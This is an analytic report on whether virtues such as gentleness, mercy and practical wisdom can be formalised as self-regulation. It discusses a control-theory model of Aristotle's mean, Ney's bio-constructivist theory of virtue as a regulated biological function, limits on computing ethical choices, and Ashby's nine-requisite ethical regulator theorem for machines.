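# Can empathy, mercy and wisdom be formalised as computable self-regulation?

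## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers, cyberneticists and computer scientists hold that moral virtues are patterns of self-regulation that a mathematician or programmer could write down as equations or code. On this view, a kind, merciful or wise person's feelings and choices keep correcting themselves in a certain way, roughly as a body keeps its temperature steady. Some add that nobody needs to design the pattern, because agents that keep adjusting to one another may settle into it. Critics answer that such accounts leave out what is essential to virtue, namely judgement that follows no rule, concern for another person, leniency that nobody is owed, and acting for the right reasons.

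No canonical work defends the whole claim for empathy, mercy and wisdom together. Its parts are spread across virtue ethics, control engineering, biology, game theory and computer science.

People are drawn to the idea for different reasons. In machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral standards into computer systems, the reason is practical. A self-driving ambulance or a robot carer has to act well, so its builders need ethics in a form that a computer can run. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues that debates over whether machines could have free will or consciousness give designers little to work with, and asks instead which ethical problems a computer can solve with the time and memory it has. Cyberneticists, who use the same mathematics to study control in animals and machines, come to the idea through their interest in purpose. Aristotle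 defined the good as that at which all things aim, and a system with feedback also aims at something, at least in an engineer's sense. Sweeting (2017), in *Cybernetics, virtue ethics and design*, makes this link explicit by discussing the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's revival of Aristotelian ethics alongside the debate over a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that helped lead to cybernetics. Philosophers who want ethics to fit into the natural world have another reason, since biologists already know a good deal about regulation.

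### Virtue, and three virtues in particular

A virtue is a lasting disposition to notice, feel, choose and act well in some part of life, and it shapes more of a person than a habit does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of an honest woman who tells the truth, but also prefers honest friends, takes no pleasure in stories of successful trickery, and treats "that would be a lie" as a reason against saying something. Someone who deals honestly because it is good for business may act the same way and still lack the virtue. Even a series of honest acts is therefore weak evidence of an honest character when the observer does not know why the person acted.

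In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes doing what a virtuous person would do from being virtuous by comparing virtues with crafts. A well-made shoe is good whatever the shoemaker was thinking, but people can do a just act without acting justly. To act justly, they must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle says that knowledge matters little for the virtues, while the other two conditions are all-important, and that people come to meet them by repeatedly doing just and temperate things.

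Some of this is easier to formalise than the rest. Engineers have a good test for firmness, which is to disturb a system and watch whether it returns to its earlier behaviour, and repeated practice is much like the training of a learning program. Choosing an act for its own sake is harder to formalise because it concerns the agent's reasons, and two agents could behave alike in every observed case while acting for different reasons.

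Good dispositions also need practical wisdom (in Greek, phronesis), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to choose it. Without practical wisdom, a compassionate child may hide a painful truth from someone who needs to hear it. Aristotle calls such incomplete goodness "natural virtue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adults have the advantage of life experience and a sense of which features of a situation matter most. In this report, "wisdom" means practical wisdom, not learning or cleverness.

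Empathy has a cognitive form, knowing what state another is in, and an affective form, having one's own state changed by it. Each can occur without the other. A confidence trickster may know exactly how his victim feels and share none of the distress, while a baby that cries because another baby is crying shares a feeling it cannot identify. Neither capacity is a virtue by itself, but it becomes part of one when it helps a person respond well.

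Mercy is treating someone in one's power less harshly than they deserve, or than the rules allow, out of concern for them. A prisoner therefore cannot show mercy to the guard who holds the keys. A judge who corrects an excessive sentence is doing justice, and one who shortens a fair sentence because the jails are full is lenient but not merciful. Game theorists use a less demanding notion, forgiveness, which means cooperating again after the other player has defected (failed to cooperate). It doesn't require having power over the other player or considering what that player deserves.

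### Feedback, equilibrium and attractors

Feedback control means measuring how far a quantity is from a target and acting to reduce the gap. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the value on the dial, called the set point, and switches the heating on or off. Feedback control can fail. A radiator keeps giving out heat after the boiler stops, so a crude thermostat lets the room overshoot the set point. A controller that reacts too strongly can also turn a small error into growing swings.

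Homeostasis, the biological relative of this idea, means keeping internal conditions within the range a living thing needs to survive. Bich and Menatti (2025) trace it from the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who described the constancy of the body's "internal environment", to Walter Cannon, who coined the word in the 1920s, and to the cyberneticists, who recast it as negative feedback around a set point. They think the recasting did harm. A householder chooses the number on a thermostat, but physiologists have often failed to find a stored number like this in the body. Where they do find a level that the body defends, that level can change, as when fever raises it or hibernation lowers it. Some researchers now prefer the term "settling points" for values that several processes converge on without any of them targeting that value.

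Bich and Menatti also object to the assumption, associated with the thermostat picture, that balance is healthy and disturbance is a fault. They are writing about medicine, but the objection also applies to ethics. A person who returned to calm within minutes of a friend's death would be well regulated in the thermostat's sense, but few would call that a virtue. The organisational account of virtue, which starts from how organisms maintain themselves, must address the same difficulty.

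An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. A pendulum has two, hanging straight down and balancing straight up, but a slight push makes it fall from the upright position. The hanging position is also an attractor, a pattern that the system settles into, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because a driver who switched sides alone would gain nothing and risk a collision. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France for the same reason, so a convention can be stable without being better than the alternative.

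### Codifiable, computable, tractable

Arguments about whether virtue can be formalised often confuse three properties, the first of which is codifiability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtue is codifiable if it can be stated in rules that settle what to do in every particular case and that a person without virtue could understand and apply. John McDowell is the philosopher best known for denying that such rules exist.

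Something is computable if a finite step-by-step procedure can work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the classic description of such a procedure: a method with finitely many exact instructions that a human being could carry out with pencil and paper and that demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". The thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing advanced independently in the 1930s, is that a simple idealised computer can carry out every such method. Some well-defined problems have no such method. For example, Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

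Something can be computable without being codifiable. Suppose a neural network learns from thousands of past cases to predict the sentences that respected judges would pass. A patient clerk with no judgement could reproduce its output by hand, but would be following millions of multiplications with no idea which facts about the offender counted or why. Somebody would first have to turn each case into numbers, which may itself take judgement. So the network's predictions are computable, yet nobody has a rule for sentencing that a person could understand and apply. An argument that virtue cannot be codified therefore leaves open whether a machine could compute what a virtuous person would do.

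A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it with realistic amounts of time and memory. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. If each ingredient had a fixed value, a diner could walk along the bar once and take the good ones. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious alone and revolting together, so finding the best salad by brute force means judging every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads. Judging one per second would take about 34 years, and each extra ingredient doubles the work. Moral choices have the same structure when the value of one action depends on which others accompany it.

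Stenseke surveys problems that the main ethical theories pose and concludes that most are intractable and that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is a weaker objection to formalising virtue than it sounds, because it concerns guaranteed best answers, usually in the worst case. Human brains also have limited time and memory, yet people can be kind without considering every possible kind act. A formal account of virtue can likewise aim for what is good enough, provided it can explain which shortcuts a good person would take.

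### Anger as a controller

Aristotle's doctrine of the mean looks like an invitation to control theory. Every virtue of character, on this doctrine, lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. For anger the virtue is gentleness. In the chapter *Of gentleness*, Aristotle places it between wrathfulness and a spiritless failure to be angry even when someone insults one's friends. Let a(t) stand for how angry a person is at step t, on a scale from 0 to 10, let m be the right amount, and let k be the share of the gap that the person closes at each step. Then

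a(t+1) = a(t) + k(m − a(t)).

With k = 0.5, m = 4 and a starting anger of 8, the first step gives 8 + 0.5 × (4 − 8) = 6. The next two give 5 and 4.5. The gap to 4 halves at each step, so anger approaches 4 without passing it. Someone who starts at 0, too placid for the occasion, rises to 2, 3 and then 3.5, approaching 4 from below. So 4 is the set point and an attractor, and its basin is the whole scale.

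*Of gentleness* contrasts wrathful people, who flare up and soon get over it, with sulky ones, who keep their anger in for a long time. The model captures this Aristotelian distinction as a difference in k. At k = 0.5, the person is within half a point of the target after three steps, while at k = 0.1 the same recovery takes twenty. If k is between 1 and 2, the person overshoots, alternating between too angry and not angry enough, but the swings shrink over time. If k is above 2, they grow.

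The equation also doesn't distinguish forgiveness from revenge, a difference that bears directly on mercy. In Aristotle's account, wrathful people get over their anger quickly because they retaliate at once, and revenge brings relief. The gentle man is "very ready to forgive". In both cases, anger can fall through the same values: 8, 6, 5, 4.5.

A greater difficulty is that the equation takes m, the right amount of anger, as given, when that amount changes with the person, the offence and the occasion. Suppose a careless remark deserves anger at level 1 and an act of cruelty deserves level 7. A man who responds to both at level 4 has the right average but is wrong both times. Aristotle's mean is not a midpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that if ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, it does not follow that six is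 right. Aristotle writes in *Of gentleness* that how much anger is too much depends on the circumstances of each case and "can only be decided by immediate perception".

Some scholars doubt that the mean for anger is chiefly an amount. J. O. Urmson read excess and deficiency as opposite errors of quantity, but Rosalind Hursthouse replied that the right object and the right occasion are not midpoints between anything. In *Understanding Aristotle's Notion of the Mean*, Stewart (2019) sides with Hursthouse and goes further, arguing that anger at grave injustice cannot be excessive. That further claim is hard to reconcile with Aristotle, for whom anger that overthrows reason has gone too far whatever its cause. The point about objects is sound, however, because anger at an innocent bystander is wrong even in moderation.

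A defender of the controller can accommodate this point by giving each person and each offence a separate target, with m = 0 for the bystander, and by letting the targets fade with time. The equation can then stay the same, but nearly all the moral judgement lies in how the targets are assigned. *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* (1987) opens with Bernard Williams's remark that the doctrine is one of the "least useful parts" of Aristotle's system, and the same complaint could be made about a controller with an unexplained m. Aristotle himself thought that no set of rules, however complicated, would settle every case. He still thought that good people deliberate and can give reasons, rather than relying on a mysterious intuition, and that some acts, including murder and theft, are always wrong. His position is evidence against a complete set of rules for finding m, but he had no means of asking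 whether some other procedure could find it.

### Four strengths of the claim

"Virtue is computable self-regulation" can mean at least four things, and the anger equation shows how they differ. The modelling claim is that a formal system can describe virtue, in this case that the equation fits how a gentle person's temper rises and falls. The building claim is that a formal system can produce virtue, so a machine running a rich enough version of the loop would become gentle. The identity claim is that gentleness is nothing more than having such a loop. The justifying claim is that some formal property of the pattern, such as its stability, shows that the pattern is good.

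None of the first three guarantees the next. A computer can model the orbits of planets without exerting any noticeable pull, and a program might predict a gentle person's anger just as well without being angry or gentle. Friction produces fire, but fire is not friction. Similarly, a program might produce virtue even though virtue consists in something more. And if gentleness were only a loop, spite might be one too, so we would still need an argument for why gentleness is better. The equation holds a person at 9 when m is 9 exactly as reliably as it holds another at 4 when m is 4, so it doesn't show which setting is better.

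For the same reason, an objection can defeat one claim without defeating the others. Proof that a method of moral reasoning is intractable counts against building a machine that uses it, but not against a model that describes how people behave. Aristotle's requirement that people choose good acts for their own sake counts most against the identity claim, because a loop that only measures and corrects may contain nothing that responds to reasons. The requirement also counts against the building claim, unless the machine has reasons of its own. The modelling claim can hold despite both objections, though a model that fits behaviour but omits the agent's reasons describes only part of a virtue.

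## Virtue as self-regulation in living things

Someone has to supply the target in the anger equation, just as someone has to set a thermostat. Living things seem to regulate themselves without anyone setting a target. Nobody decided how much oxygen a dog's blood should carry, yet the dog's heart can do its job well or badly. If character works the same way, virtues are functions in the same sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart, and the standards for anger or courage come from the kind of system a person is. Ney's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Bio-Constructivism* (2025), makes the fullest case for this view.

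Ney begins with a likeness in how people judge organisms and characters. People see cruelty as a defect of character, much as they see short sight as a defect of eyesight. They also think a miser still ought to give, just as a wolf still ought to join the hunt when a mutation keeps her from it. Ney uses "function-based naturalism" for any theory that takes this likeness seriously and treats virtue as one kind of biological function.

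### The dilemma for a biological ethics

Linking ethics to biology may answer what Ney calls the challenge from science. People arguing about ethics seem to be trying to discover facts, since they give reasons for their conclusions and accuse one another of mistakes. But philosophers rarely settle ethical disputes, and Ney worries that ethics may resemble astrology or physiognomy, the study of character through faces. Both had experts and elaborate arguments but no real subject matter. Scientists can explain why people believed in astrology without supposing that the planets affect anyone's fate. If they could explain moral beliefs without supposing that anything is right or wrong, ethics would look like a similar mistake. But if virtues are biological functions, dismissing talk of virtue would also mean dismissing talk of what hearts and kidneys are for.

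The danger is that biology will then settle too many ethical questions. It makes sense to ask, "A well-functioning human would have ten children, but why should I?" But the question would be confused if the function of human reasoning about action were to leave as many descendants as possible. Ney uses "hypostatisation" for the mistake of placing some way of being human beyond ethical criticism. He illustrates it with MacIntyre's reading of the *Iliad*, in which Achilles can ask what a war-hero should do next but cannot reason about whether to be one. Modern people can question any role they occupy, and a theory of ethics has to allow for that.

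Ney argues that evolutionary theories of function leave no such room. Some define a trait's function as whatever it does to improve an organism's chances of passing on its genes. Herbert Spencer drew on similar ideas in the nineteenth century when he argued against helping people who could not look after themselves. Other theories define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection preserved it. If selection favoured a tendency to side with people who look like oneself, a racially biased employer's mind would be working properly, and the bias would count as a virtue. Biologists may doubt that such a tendency evolved, but whether racism is a vice should not depend on what helped people's ancestors to survive.

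### Goodness in the life of a species

Philippa Foot, Michael Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse, the best-known neo-Aristotelian naturalists, start instead from the life form of a species, meaning its characteristic way of living. Thompson calls statements about a life form, such as "the domestic dog has four legs", natural-historical judgements. They can be true despite exceptions, such as dogs with three legs. They do not report averages either, since adult mayflies reproduce although most mayflies die too young to do so. Woodford compares this approach with evolutionary accounts of purpose and identifies its key concept as a life-cycle pattern. For Foot, a trait is good if members of a species need it to obtain some good that belongs to their way of life. An oak needs strong roots, and similarly human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises.

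Thompson denies that anyone could derive these judgements from biological findings. Making one means interpreting everything one knows about a species, as a listener does in judging a piece of music to be melancholy, and no one could reduce the process to a set of rules. He also thinks that biologists depend on such judgements from the start, since they could not recognise a new jellyfish as alive without already seeing it as having some form of life. Separating the life form from scientific biology seems to protect ethics from hypostatisation, because no laboratory result can then prove that a trait is a virtue.

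Ney objects to the separation because the everyday picture of species conflicts with evolution. Children as young as three infer that an elephant's parents were elephants. Repeating that inference for every generation leads to the false conclusion that all the elephant's ancestors were elephants too. If neo-Aristotelians keep the everyday picture, their ethics relies on outdated biology and is open to the comparison with astrology. If they update it, they may bring in evolutionary ideas about function and reintroduce the problem they were trying to avoid.

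Some philosophers prefer to combine Foot's work with biology. Eckert (2025) answers objections to Foot's work by drawing on Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology who makes whole organisms and their goal-directed activity central to explaining evolution. Ney objects to Walsh that drawing a concept of the human way of life from biological observation would again put that way of life beyond criticism. The objection holds if biologists' descriptions settle ethical questions by themselves. Someone who treats those descriptions as one consideration among several can avoid it, but then has to explain what else counts. Ney tries to do this himself, using a different idea of function.

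### How a trait gets a function, and how it fails

He takes this idea from the organisational account, which Mossio (2009) and colleagues set out. A rock lasts by staying as it is, whereas an organism lasts by constantly replacing its materials and repairing its parts. A function is a part's contribution to this work. In its basic form, the account sets three conditions for a trait to have one:

1. The trait helps to maintain the organism by making some of the processes that the organism needs more likely.
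2. The organism in turn helps to maintain the trait.
3. The parts that do this work form a closed network, in which each depends on the others, directly or through a chain.

The heart qualifies because it pumps blood, which the other organs need, and because its own tissue would die without oxygen from the blood. An alga needs sunlight, but sunlight is not a functional part of the alga because the alga does nothing to sustain it. The sound of a heartbeat has no function because nothing in the body regularly depends on it, even though it might lead a rescue dog to someone buried in an avalanche.

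These conditions do not depend on evolutionary history. Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, uses the same account to defend Foot. One of her examples is Hopper, a goat without forelimbs who learned to move rather like a kangaroo. Natural selection had never favoured that gait in goats, but it clearly helped Hopper. Ney replies that selection could have favoured a general capacity to adapt to an unusual body, so the example does not refute evolutionary theories.

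A theory of virtue also has to describe parts that fail, since vices are failures. When a patient depends on dialysis because her kidneys no longer clean her blood, her kidneys have failed. But if a function is a present contribution, they seem to have no function to fail at. Ney follows Mossio and others in solving this problem with regulation. For example, blood-clotting cells respond when a vessel leaks, and an animal with a torn tendon feels pain and changes how it walks. On this account, a trait malfunctions when it has a function but fails to deliver something that other parts need to work well, and a regulatory subsystem responds to the failure without fully making up for it.

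The patient's kidneys malfunction in this sense because her other organs need clean blood, her body and her decisions respond to the lack of it, and dialysis is a poorer substitute. Someone who puts on a coat in cold weather is not malfunctioning, because the coat fully makes up for the shortfall. Ney says a trait has a "regulated function" when another subsystem would correct its failures in this way, and a "bare function" when it makes a steady contribution that nothing corrects. Only regulated functions can go wrong, so virtues must be regulated functions.

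Under the definition, a kidney that filters a little has a function that it performs badly. But it is still unclear how a kidney that has stopped completely can have that function, since it contributes nothing. The problem is less serious for character. Ney treats courage, cowardice and recklessness as better and worse forms of one trait, a person's attitude to danger. A coward still has that trait, and it affects what he does.

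On this account, self-maintenance can involve change. The dialysis patient, for example, survives by changing how her body works. Ney regards negative emotions as signals to change course and, in extreme cases, to reorganise one's mental life. He therefore need not admire someone who is calm within minutes of a friend's death, as the thermostat picture seemed to require. That person may have failed to adjust to life without the friend.

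### From kidneys to character

For Ney, a character trait is a lasting feature of a person that affects which considerations the person treats as reasons. Situationist psychologists doubt that many people have such broad traits, but his account needs only some stable dispositions. These dispositions meet the basic conditions for a function fairly easily. If John is shy, for example, his shyness would not outlast him, so he maintains it, and it influences how he lives. Caution protects the body from injury. Friendliness gives a person a good reputation, so others will help with things like moving house. Some traits keep a mind stable by helping a person recover from panic or despair, and others help families and traditions continue.

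Ney finds the necessary regulation in self-control. For example, a woman who has decided that she is too timid sees a child drowning in rough water. She judges that she could probably save him, but she is afraid to jump. Her earlier decision leads her to jump despite her fear. Her thinking compensates for her fear roughly as the nervous system compensates for a weak heart by narrowing the blood vessels to keep up the blood pressure.

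A braver woman would have jumped at once, without using her capacity to regulate herself. Ney holds that a well-regulated character often needs little regulating. Less virtuous people have to remind themselves that virtue requires them to visit a friend in hospital, but fully virtuous people go because the friend needs them.

Fear also shows why character needs regulating. A frightened person looks for more signs of danger and finds them, her heart races, and noticing this makes her more afraid. This is positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, and Ney thinks appetite, anger and sexual desire can escalate in the same way. In his theory, courage, patience and temperance consist of the mechanisms that stop the escalation before it takes over. This is the part of his theory closest to control engineering.

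Most regulators in the body respond to one kind of failure, as clotting responds to bleeding. Ethical inquiry, the effort to work out how to act or what sort of person to be, can respond to almost any failure in how a person acts, whether it threatens her body, her peace of mind, her children or a stranger. Ney therefore calls ethical inquiry a general regulatory subsystem, and he thinks that only human beings have one. On his account, a virtue is a character trait that contributes to self-maintenance and that ethical inquiry regulates in favour of. He calls the full theory bio-constructivism, because ethical inquiry helps to construct the biological facts that it describes.

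### Weighing one kind of self-maintenance against another

Contributions to self-maintenance often conflict. Drinking wine with friends, for example, may steady a person's mind but shorten her life. Ney considers what would happen if biology determined how to weigh such effects. If individual survival came first, the ideal person would be a "health freak" who puts longevity before nearly everything. If the family line came first, it would be a "brood parent" with as many children as possible. If mental stability came first, it would be a pleasure-seeker willing to live in a machine that simulated a perfect life. A formula could combine all these goods, perhaps by counting one extra year of a person's life as equal to 10,000 extra years of survival for the lineage. Ney grants that someone might tune the numbers until the results looked acceptable, but he rejects the formula because it would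 turn ethics into the technical problem of reaching a goal that nobody could question.

His argument bears on any attempt to write virtue as an equation. A program that maximised a fixed weighted sum of goods would be a clear case of hypostatisation, however well its designers chose the weights.

Without a fixed weighting, the opposite problem arises. Drinking and abstaining each contribute something, so whichever one a person chose through ethical inquiry would be virtuous for that person. Someone who decided to become a vegetarian would be right, but would have been just as right to decide against it. Nobody could be mistaken, so careful thought would be pointless.

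Ney avoids this problem by arguing that the function of ethical inquiry is to make people effective agents, who do not undo their own earlier work and whom others can rely on. Being such an agent helps with every kind of self-maintenance. On this view, a trait is a virtue if a person's ethical inquiry would favour it when performing this function as well as possible, even if it does not favour that trait now.

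Several constraints follow. People should keep their earlier judgements unless they have a reason to change them, and should make conflicting judgements consistent. What they demand of themselves must be possible. A woman who resolves to work 70 hours a week at a hedge fund and give away 95 per cent of her pay has made a mistake if nobody like her could keep it up. Their way of life must normally let them be reasonably healthy and content. They should also be able to share their conclusions openly, at least with the people their actions affect. A man who decides that deceiving others for gain is virtuous cannot announce this without spoiling his plan.

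Much of the moral argument depends on the demand for openness. Slaveholders could not reason honestly with the people they enslaved, who had good reason to mislead them, so they lost knowledge and trust that ethical inquiry needs. Ney concludes that slavery is vicious in every society, whatever its members believe. He accepts relativism on many other questions, because ethical inquiry begins with judgements that people already hold, and two communities could both reason perfectly and reach different answers.

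### Loops that maintain themselves

Critics object that the organisational account finds functions where none exist. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Christopher Boorse, Bob's body fat makes exercise unpleasant, so he avoids exercise and keeps the fat. The fat and the inactivity help to maintain each other, so on this account the function of the fat seems to be to stop Bob exercising. Chronic anxiety has the same structure, because anxious people notice more threats and so remain anxious.

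According to Ney, Moosavi excludes such cases because they do not contribute to the organism's welfare. Ney wants to avoid this answer because it relies on a notion of welfare that biologists cannot explain in other terms. He argues that Bob's fat and inactivity form a small loop of their own, isolated from the network that links heart, lungs and kidneys. Mossio and colleagues exclude candle flames on similar grounds, because a flame does not have different parts that contribute in different ways. Ney adds that no subsystem in Bob regulates in favour of the loop, and that some regulate against it.

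The appeal to isolation will not exclude every bad loop. A grudge can draw in a man's memories, friendships and ambitions until most of his life helps to sustain it. The grudge is still disqualified because he would reject it if his ethical inquiry worked well. Excluding bad loops therefore depends mostly on regulation, which can fail too. Ney describes "cultural pathologies", practices that persist by distorting the reasoning that might have ended them. In a slave society, free citizens profit from slavery, find arguments for it and ignore the objections of the enslaved, so their actual ethical inquiry supports a vice. Identifying the fault requires an idealised inquiry that is free of contradiction and open to everyone the practice affects.

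### Virtues that cost the agent

A firefighter who dies saving strangers is a problem for a theory based on self-maintenance. Part of Ney's answer is that a trait's function depends on how it works across a range of likely circumstances, so courage can be functional even if it sometimes kills someone. He also denies that virtuous people must care about self-maintenance, since they can value other people for their own sake. But neither point explains a stable willingness to die for strangers.

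Ney relies here on forms of self-maintenance that extend beyond the individual. The organisational account needs them anyway, because without them the reproductive organs would have no function. A parent who raises a child maintains a lineage, and animals that help rear their relatives' young do so less directly. Ney extends the idea to "quasi-lineages", groups of creatures with a similar organisation, such as all human beings or even all sentient animals. A large enough benefit to such a group can outweigh the loss of the agent's life.

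This extension is doubtful. A parent's body produces the child's, so one process continues from one to the other. The firefighter and the stranger may share little more than a resemblance, and repairing a neighbour's car does nothing to maintain one's own, even if the cars are the same model. Ney replies that a daughter, a nephew and a stranger differ only in degree, and that helping can itself create the connection. If he is right, almost any help to any similar creature counts as self-maintenance, so self-maintenance does little to distinguish virtue from vice. His theory can then allow for self-sacrifice without explaining why it is admirable. Critics will add that a drowning child matters because of what drowning means for the child, not because the child resembles the rescuer. Ney can answer that he is describing what virtue is, and that virtuous people may think only of the child. This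 reconciles his theory with their motives but doesn't explain what makes the rescue good.

Mercy raises a milder form of the same problem. Ney argues that clemency in war is a universal virtue. Cruelty escalates and becomes a habit that soldiers may bring home, and rules of restraint benefit every side, because each generally loses more from suffering cruelty than it gains from inflicting it. These are good reasons for restraint between armies that may meet again. A victor who spares helpless prisoners when he has nothing to fear from anyone shows mercy more clearly, but he doesn't need the protection that shared rules provide. Ney's only remaining reason for him to be merciful is that cruelty would damage his own character, and that reason doesn't take the prisoners into account.

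### Whether the account is circular

Ney describes ethical inquiry as an attempt to discover which traits are virtues, and virtues as the traits that this inquiry would favour when working well. These descriptions form a circle, and an inquiry that simply decided its own results could not discover anything. Ney can break the circle because what it takes for ethical inquiry to work well does not depend on its conclusions. For example, a woman may be wrong about whether her judgements leave her constantly undoing her own plans, because that is a matter of fact.

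It is harder to say why anyone should care about the outcome. A doubter may accept that well-functioning ethical inquiry favours honesty and still ask why she should be honest. Ney first replies that she can pursue the question through ethical inquiry, where she will almost certainly conclude that wanting to be virtuous is itself a virtue. He admits that this is "uncomfortably circular". He also offers a more speculative reply from enactivism, a theory that traces the meaning of thoughts to how living things keep themselves going. On this theory, if judgements about her own virtue never moved the doubter to act, they would not be about anything, and neither would her doubt. Even if that is correct, it shows only that she must already feel some pull towards virtue. She can still ask whether to follow it, just as people can ask whether to follow a pull towards revenge.

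Her question also suggests that Ney has not wholly avoided hypostatisation, because his view gives consistency, cooperation and the effective pursuit of goals a fixed role in determining which ethical conclusions are correct. Someone drawn to a life of impulse may question their value, but the standard for judging her answer already favours effective agents. His view still has a real advantage over the evolutionary theories, since it allows no biologist to tell people to have more children or to live longer.

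### Whether anyone could compute it

Ney says little about computation, but he insists that ethical inquiry follows its own logic and is not a branch of science. Two features of his account make it hard to write down as rules. First, when constraints conflict, as when a person can stay healthy only by being dishonest, he offers no general ranking and leaves the decision to that person's other ethical judgements. Second, he thinks people learn what is possible for human beings from a lifetime of dealing with others. They organise this knowledge partly in stories, and nobody can yet represent it formally.

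Virtue might still be computable, like the predictions of the sentencing network, even if its logic differs from biology's. The logic of arithmetic also differs from biology's, yet calculators can do arithmetic. Ney holds that natural science can in principle explain human behaviour, including ethical argument. If the processes involved are computable, which is a further assumption, some program could reproduce a person's ethical reasoning. Most of his constraints set minimum standards, which helps because the program would not have to find the best possible result. It could start from a community's judgements, check them for contradictions and impossible demands, and revise them. In the anger equation, this would mean repeatedly adjusting m.

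Reproducing people's actual reasoning would not be enough, however, because a faithful simulation of a slaveholder's ethical inquiry would reproduce the slaveholder's defence of slavery. Ney defines virtue by what people would conclude in the closest possible world where their inquiry worked as well as it could. He gives no procedure for finding that world or measuring how close it is, so he defines a correct answer without providing a way to compute it. Whether a general method exists remains an open question.

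The building claim faces a separate obstacle because, on the organisational account, only systems that maintain themselves have functions. A program that predicted a good person's choices but did nothing to keep itself in existence would have no functions of its own, and so no virtues in Ney's sense. His theory supports the identity claim for human beings, but the claim could apply to a machine only if the machine maintained itself, as living things do.

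## Virtue as something a machine can be built to run

Most people who try to build virtuous machines work out which parts a machine would need to behave well and build some of them, without waiting for a machine that maintains itself as a living thing does. This forces them to make decisions that a philosopher can postpone. A philosopher can write that a generous person gives the right amount, but a programmer has to replace "the right amount" with a number or a procedure. Anyone who studies the program can then separate what the builder put in by hand from what emerged when it ran.

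The hard part of the anger equation was setting its target, m. Builders have taken their targets from the law, admired people, a reward that represents flourishing, and simulated guilt.

### Targets from the law

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Mick Ashby (2020) proposes an "ethical regulator theorem". A regulator is anything that keeps another system in an acceptable state, so the word covers thermostats, nurses, companies and governments. Ashby lists nine properties and argues that a regulator is both effective and ethical if and only if it has all of them.

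The list grew out of two older results in cybernetics. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces. For example, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating can't cool a room in a heatwave. Roger Conant and Ashby published the second result, the good regulator theorem, in 1970 and summed it up in the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

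Conant and Ross Ashby proved a narrower claim than their slogan suggests. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), their theorem shows that a regulator must be a simplified copy of the system it regulates if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible and is also as simple as possible. The original version assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that chance plays no part, assumptions that never hold for a nurse trying to calm a frightened patient. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader theorem with a weaker idea of a model. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial,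 so a machine that reliably keeps patients calm need not contain any rich understanding of them.

Mick Ashby also noticed that a "good" regulator in these results is only good at regulating. He therefore separates effective regulators from ethical ones. His nine requisites are easier to follow with an example, such as a robot that hands out medicines in a care home:

1. Purpose: goals in a clear order of priority, such as safety before speed.
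2. Truth: reliable information about the past and present, and ways to cope with errors and lies.
3. Variety: enough possible actions for the situations that may arise.
4. Predictability: models good enough to forecast what each action will do.
5. Intelligence: the ability to select the best action.
6. Influence: a working connection to the thing it regulates, such as a drawer that opens.
7. Ethics: rules in a clear order of priority, which override the goals.
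8. Integrity: protection against faults and tampering in every part.
9. Transparency: records that let others prove afterwards whether it acted ethically.

The first six make a regulator effective, and a competent burglar has all of them. Ethics, integrity and transparency make it ethical as well.

Ashby expresses effectiveness as the product of the first six requisites, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If five of them are 0.9 and the sixth is 0.1, the product is about 0.06, so one weak requisite makes the whole system ineffective. He grants that nobody can measure these values meaningfully and offers the formula only to show how the requisites depend on one another. He accounts for ethics by subtracting it from variety, because rules remove options. Under this formula, an honest politician is less effective than an otherwise equal dishonest one.

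The subtraction leaves out the options that virtue adds. People confide in someone who keeps secrets, and an honest politician can make promises that voters believe. A kind person may notice a way to help that others would miss. Ashby's rules cannot make a machine generate kind actions, although they can block cruel ones it has already generated.

His arguments do not prove the theorem. To show that each requisite is necessary, he asks readers to cover it with a thumb on a diagram and consider whether the remaining system could still be effective or ethical. To show that the nine requisites are sufficient, he reports that he has found no system that needs a tenth. He promises to add one if somebody finds it, so the theorem is really a checklist that he can extend after every counterexample.

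It may still be a good checklist. Ashby asks three questions about each requisite: how the system could fail or be subverted there, how to improve it, and whether it is adequate. He applies these 27 questions to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor to tell how steeply the aircraft was climbing. Faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Asking how the software's information could fail would have pointed to that sensor. This is hindsight, but the question takes little effort to ask and does not require knowing about the crashes.

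The seventh requisite, ethics, matters most for virtue. Ashby requires it to take the form of "unambiguously prioritized rules", but critics of codification, such as McDowell, deny that ethics can be put in that form. Ashby's thumb test cannot settle the dispute, because it shows only that an ethical regulator needs some way to exclude bad actions, and considerate nurses do this without consulting a ranked list. If McDowell is right that no such list could capture their judgement, these nurses are counterexamples to the theorem.

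Ashby uses "ethical" to mean acceptable in a particular society under its laws and customs. A self-driving car that crosses into India would load an Indian traffic module, in which the rule against hitting cows might rank above the rule against hitting dogs. In his view, even an apparent dilemma, such as whether to divert a runaway train to reduce the number of deaths, becomes trivial once lawmakers have decided it. He accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey evil laws, including those of Nazi Germany, and leaves that problem to politics.

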